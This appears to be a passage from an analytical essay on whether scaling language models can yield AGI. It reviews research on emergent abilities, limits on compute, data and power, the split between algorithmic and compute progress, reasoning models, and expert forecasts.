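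More recent experiments suggest that emergent abilities depend partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The models' results on addition fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed small models through training, with ten random starts at each of five sizes. It reports that an ability appears abruptly when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to for that task.

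These findings are compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a network learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at different times, their average effect on the loss will still be smooth. I think the most plausible reading of the dispute is that many of the famous jumps were partly due to how the tests were scored, but some abilities do appear abruptly in a particular network, and a smooth loss curve doesn't show when.

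### Forecasting test scores

P2 would be better supported if researchers could forecast a larger model's test scores from those of smaller ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

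Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion at Apple. They skipped the loss and related accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. Suppose a model scores 50%, so that −log Q is 0.69, and α is 0.2. Ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 0.63, which lowers it to 0.44 and raises accuracy to about 65%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted such curves to smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of two percentage points. The largest average error, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points.

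The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models using a consistent recipe. When fitting the curves, they also left out models that scored less than five points above chance, the ones that would show an ability about to emerge. Their method can therefore extend an existing trend but can't predict when a new one will begin. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the hundredfold steps in the table of losses.

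According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what can be learned about large models from small ones, loss corresponds to capability across different sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same. That condition complicates the scaling argument, because bigger models need more data and developers eventually have to look for it in new places.

Pre-training error is a fair guide to how much a model knows but a poor guide to how well it reasons after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, including general knowledge and graduate-level science, that score hardly changed from one period to the next. On hard mathematics, it kept rising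 for the same pre-training compute.

Together these results support a weaker version of P2, which is that lower prediction error usually brings better scores on tests like those researchers already use. They don't establish that lower error brings competence at unfamiliar tasks, and nobody knows what level of error would correspond to AGI.

### P3: scale can keep growing

Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute requires about ten times the text. By one of their estimates, a model with a trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens and 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale the largest training runs probably reached in 2025. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs 292 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times as many as the public collection Dolma contains.

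Their results also assume that the model sees each piece of text only about once. High-quality text is already scarce enough that Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Developers can add images, recordings and text written by other models, but the formula doesn't estimate the value of a repeated or machine-written token. The evidence for P1 is therefore somewhat weaker once fresh text runs out.

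The supply of chips limits how fast training runs can grow. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run keeps a constant share of this supply, a hundredfold increase in its computing power takes five years. Each further row in the table of losses would then take five years and bring half the improvement of the row before.

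Electricity supply is harder to increase. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres lists the largest, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. Without more efficient chips, a training run with 100 times the computation that site can do in the same time would need about 95 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on its projections, which implies that they now use an average of about 57 gigawatts. The agency says that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth.

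Spending has a similar limit. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. No company can multiply that sum by 100, so most of any further hundredfold increase has to come from cheaper and more efficient computing.

None of these limits stops scaling at a particular size. One more hundredfold step looks feasible within several years, but a second would depend on much better chips and new sources of data. Better algorithms would ease all these limits by getting more out of the same compute. P3 only requires growth to last until AGI arrives, so whether one or two steps are enough depends on P2 and P4.

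### P4: nothing essential is missing

Critics and developers have both been wrong before about which ingredients language models were missing. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's one-directional design or its training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. This case is a reason to ask why more scale couldn't supply a supposedly missing ingredient, though it doesn't show that every gap will close. For three proposed ingredients, there are fairly specific answers.

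**Learning after deployment.** A model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. It can use what a user tells it only while that information stays in its input. It lacks what researchers call continual learning. Scaling laws describe the error of a finished network, and a lower loss doesn't make that network keep learning. On the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, although GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's. Developers can retrain a model on its recent experience, but new training can damage old skills. Notes and long inputs may be enough for many jobs, if such workarounds count as learning.

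Pre-training gives a model whatever people happened to write, but a learner that chooses its own observations can need far fewer of them. Suppose one bulb in a string of 1,000 is dead, and a meter can show whether any section contains it. Someone who chooses which section to test can halve the possibilities each time and find the bulb in ten tests, while someone who only watches others test single bulbs in random order will need about 500 on average. This is a weakness of passive prediction, but agents already choose their next observation, and reinforcement learning rewards them for choosing well. The weakness is therefore an argument against relying on size alone, but not against combining scaling with engineering.

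**Causal knowledge.** Suppose that half of a hospital's patients take a drug, and that 80% of them recover, compared with 50% of the others. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and doctors may have given it to the milder cases. Both explanations fit the same records, so a network could predict those records perfectly without having learned which is true. The explanations lead to different predictions only when someone changes who gets the drug. If every patient gets it, 80% will recover under the first explanation and 65% under the second.

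A model can learn many causal facts by reading reports of controlled trials, and an agent can also run experiments. But reading and experimenting don't guarantee understanding. In simulated universes with altered laws of physics, AI systems sometimes made accurate predictions without finding the right mechanism.

I think continual learning is the strongest of these candidates. Present agents act and experiment, though not always well, but lasting learning from experience would require developers to change how they train and run models. De Freitas and LeCun disputed the same question in 2022, whether such a change would be engineering or a fundamentally new idea.

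### A claimed proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have refuted P4 mathematically. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

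Their proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a human's behaviour in it. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The engineer's method doesn't even have to find such a program every time. The standard is very low, so a proof that nobody could meet it would be striking. The argument runs:

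1. Suppose some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which.
3. Give these examples to the fast method. If it finds a program that beats chance, the labels are predictable, and otherwise they aren't.
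4. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that problem is known to be intractable, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the flaw in step 3. The method in step 1 only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, while Perfect-vs-Chance can supply examples of almost anything, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules), so a method could learn from it and still fail on other examples from Perfect-vs-Chance.

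Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions about other tasks. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs", the argument would prove that no computer can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit that behaviour, as some networks suit photographs. Another possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, so people do long calculations on paper, and the written steps could make the behaviour much easier to learn.

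Guerzhoy's criticism of the proof by van Rooij and colleagues succeeds. They proved only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a fast program could generate, and computer scientists already knew something close to that. Even if their argument were sound, it wouldn't cover most definitions of AGI, which require competence at human tasks rather than human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

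## What has driven progress since Gato

Progress since Gato fits the "size plus engineering" version of the scaling-only view much better than the "size alone" version. Models have grown since 2022, but between 2023 and 2025 most of their new ability came from changes in how they were trained and from longer computation before each answer. Pre-training has improved quickly again since early 2026, though probably not just because the runs got bigger.

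The improvements fall into five groups, and people disagree about which of them count as scaling:

| Source of improvement | What changes | Does it count as scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training runs | More parameters, text and compute | Yes |
| Better algorithms and data | The model learns more from each operation | No |
| Reinforcement learning | The model practises on problems with results that software can score | Introducing it was a change of method, but doing more of it is scaling |
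| Longer reasoning | The model writes more intermediate steps before it answers | Only if scaling includes compute at the time of use |
| Tools | The model can search, run code or check a proof | No |

### Separating compute from algorithms

All five changed over the same few years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The best-known attempt starts by putting every model on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks using this formula:

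score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and if α is 1, one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. Because many benchmarks have some tested models in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

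A second formula separates compute from everything else:

C = k × log F + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of more compute, and b covers all other improvements. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so better methods could not explain the differences within a family. The average k over three generations of LLaMA models was 0.168. With that value, b rose by about 0.297 a year among the best models. Getting the same benefit from compute alone would take exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute every year, which is why algorithmic efficiency is estimated to grow sixfold a year.

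The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total. On these figures, better methods supplied roughly 54% of the progress and extra compute the rest. But the three LLaMA generations gave quite different values of k. The lowest value raises the share from better methods to about 73%, and the highest lowers it to about 47%. Ho and colleagues estimate the yearly efficiency gain at between 1-fold and 50-fold. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess of 60% or 80% for algorithms' share.

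Earlier estimates were lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, or threefold a year. It also concluded that growth in compute had probably contributed more than algorithms to the most recent gains.

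Because F counts only training compute, the "algorithmic" term b includes gains from better data, new kinds of training and longer reasoning. A model that scores higher because it works on each question for ten minutes therefore counts as an algorithmic advance. The percentages also assume that one unit of capability is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. If so, any exact division of progress depends partly on the chosen scale.

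### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

Some algorithms help little in a small model but a lot in a big one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design for text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training) seemed to give about the same advantage at every size.

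Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Suppose a company adopts this design and also scales up from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations. The total gain is equivalent to 400,000 times the original compute. If the company scales up first, the design contributes a factor of 4, or 11% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If it changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 1.1, or less than 1%. Both orders produce the same model, so the design's contribution has no single correct value.

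The efficiency gain a company quotes depends on the compute budget at which it compares algorithms. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company instead trained a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵, the old algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies use the first method, which credits algorithms with some of the benefit of extra compute.

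### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the clearest public test of what a larger pre-training run can do by itself. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that it had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. It lacked the reinforcement learning that had turned earlier OpenAI models into reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it would not "crush benchmarks", and Gary Marcus called it a "nothing burger".

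In fact GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its size would predict. With a k of 0.168, ten times the compute should add about nine points on Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137, which is 11 points above the first GPT-4. It was disappointing because reinforcement learning had already achieved more with less pre-training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports a comparison by Kaplan, who combined OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's own version of the index:

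| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. At nine points per tenfold increase in pre-training compute, OpenAI would have needed roughly 250 times as much compute to get the same improvement from size. This figure is very rough because k comes from much smaller models. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

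Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning accounts for some of the gain too, but the two effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning taught these models to reason at length. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, isolates one effect of using more computation to answer each question. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When o1 made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%. When a scoring program chose the best of 1,000 attempts, it solved 93%. All three o1 results used the same parameters, so the gain from 74% to 93% came entirely from generating more answers per question and choosing among them.

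Access to tools can also raise a model's scores substantially. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored about 25% without tools and about 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The software around a model also affects its scores, as the tripling of OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

The timing also suggests that reinforcement learning mattered. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

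In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thinks most of Anthropic's recent speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. If that is right, the speed-up comes from a change of method that each company makes once, and there is less reason to expect it to lead to further speed-ups.

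### The companies' own accounts

Progress from pre-training has sped up in 2026. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes the figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability a model gives to the next token from 40% to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

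Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. The sharp fall in loss since then is strong evidence against the popular idea that pre-training had hit a wall.

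OpenAI's chart is weaker evidence that size caused the improvement. It plots loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see loss plotted against training compute. The test text also comes from OpenAI's own code, so adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without making the model better at much else. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small and that a change of tokenizer may have affected the comparison.

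Anthropic's Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the same discussion points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

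A rough calculation supports Kaplan. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a model trained with 10²⁶ had at most about five times as much compute. At nine points per tenfold increase, the extra compute would add about six points. The top score on Epoch's index had reached 154 by November 2025, 28 points above GPT-4, and a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 presumably scored higher. Extra training compute would then explain less than a quarter of that model's lead over GPT-4.

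This is evidence against the "compute first" thesis, at least if the thesis is about the compute used to train the final model. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running many experiments, each of which uses compute, so more chips can speed up progress even if the final training runs hardly grow.

Google DeepMind gave compute more of the credit in October 2026, the month Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Argon scored above the company's long-run trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. The company saw no significant speed-up from AI doing its own research. The following month, however, The News International quoted the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu,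 as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Google and Anthropic may both be describing themselves accurately. Google has more computing power of its own than Anthropic, and may have found it easier to make progress by using more of it. But neither company has published enough for outsiders to repeat the calculation, and both have commercial reasons for the accounts they give.

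### Whether reinforcement learning counts as scaling

Marcus sees this history as a vindication. He argues that pure scaling failed, as GPT-4.5 showed, and that other methods rescued the field. His July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that the models improved because they could use code interpreters. Code interpreters are symbolic systems, which he had long said neural networks would need.

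Proponents of scaling reply that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are just new things to scale. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning followed the same rule as pre-training, "more compute = better performance". It had used about ten times as much training compute and reasoning as it had for o1, and the results were still improving.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's models as evidence. Going from GPT-4o to o1, which was mainly a change in method, added 15.5 points, while going from o1 to o3, which was mainly more of the same method, added 6.5. Marcus can cite the larger gain from the change in method. His opponents can answer that reinforcement learning was hardly a fundamentally new idea, since it was already decades old and DeepMind had used it to train the experts that Gato copied.

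Code interpreters are better evidence for Marcus's view, since people wrote their rules by hand. But nobody built those rules into the network. It learned to write programs from examples and practice, and its output determines when they run. In 2022 de Freitas said that big networks could learn to create and manipulate symbols, and a network that writes its own Python fits that description fairly well. Marcus is right that the complete system contains symbolic parts, but there is less support for his view that researchers would have to design them into the model's reasoning.

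Sutskever also disputes the scaling side's reading, but for a different reason. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said of reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling," because it uses a great deal of compute for relatively little learning. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 20,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning has been extremely productive so far, but if Sutskever is right, each further step will take a lot of compute.

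De Freitas moved to Microsoft AI in 2024 and does not appear to have published a reassessment of his claim. The closest is a 2025 post in which he dismissed the idea that reinforcement learning, attention or any other single technique is all you need, and said that progress takes thousands of people working on things like data pipelines and infrastructure. This restates the engineering half of his 2022 position in a less triumphant tone.

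His version describes the last four years well. His list included larger networks, better data, more efficient training, longer memory and learning from live experience, which account for most of the progress. But the list was so broad that it was likely to include the next advance anyway. The progress also fits Sutton's bitter lesson, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are both general methods that improve with compute.

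### Positions taken in 2025 and 2026

Sutskever's position has moved furthest. In the interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that making everything 100 times larger would transform AI. He then clarified in a post that scaling present methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important will continue to be missing". He thinks the missing part is the ability to generalize as well as people do. A model that learned a new job from as little experience as a person needs would refute this view, but continued progress on benchmarks doesn't.

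Sutton does not regard language models as a clear case of his bitter lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is closer to what he wants, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But the model still starts from human text, and it normally stops learning when the developer releases it.

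LeCun has not softened his view of scaling. In a 2025 interview with Big Technology he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". He left Meta at the end of that year to start a company that builds world models, and told the Financial Times in January 2026 that language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". His claim is about the method's eventual limit, so the mathematical results of the past few months don't strictly contradict it, but they make it harder to say where that limit is.

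Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, holds the view closest to de Freitas's. In December 2025 he said that the field must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because it would be at least "a key component of the final AGI system" and could be the whole system. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. In February 2026 he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as areas where AI still fell short. Agents have clearly improved at long tasks since then. Continual learning seems the least likely of the three to come from more scale.

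### The AAAI survey and Todd's forecasts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two thirds of the respondents worked in academia, about half were in North America, and a fifth were students.

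This figure has several weaknesses as a measure of the field's opinion, though people often cite it as one. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent AI researchers in general. Academics seldom get to train the largest models, which may make them less familiar with what scaling can do, though they also have less financial stake in the answer. The survey is also dated, since it came out before o3. Its wording is ambiguous too. Respondents who took "current approaches" to mean larger pre-training runs were rejecting only "size alone", while those who included reinforcement learning, tools and whatever engineers might add were also rejecting de Freitas's view. The 76% probably includes both groups, and we can't tell from the survey how many respondents were in each.

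Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts seems to suggest the opposite, because it found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were furthest off. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

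Both findings can be right because they address different questions. Todd scored predictions about how fast AI would advance by any means, while the AAAI asked whether scaling alone would be enough to produce general intelligence. Progress can be faster than predicted and still fall short of that goal. Much of the unexpected progress also came from new training methods and better algorithms, which some respondents would not have counted as scaling.

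Todd's results are still a reason to trust the 76% somewhat less. Experts who underestimated how far AI would get in 18 months may also have underestimated how far the same methods can eventually go. The adjustment should be modest, because revenue and benchmark scores are much easier to extrapolate than the arrival of AGI. Company leaders judged the pace of progress best, but none of the forecasts that Todd could score by October 2026 tested whether they were also right about how far the methods can eventually go.
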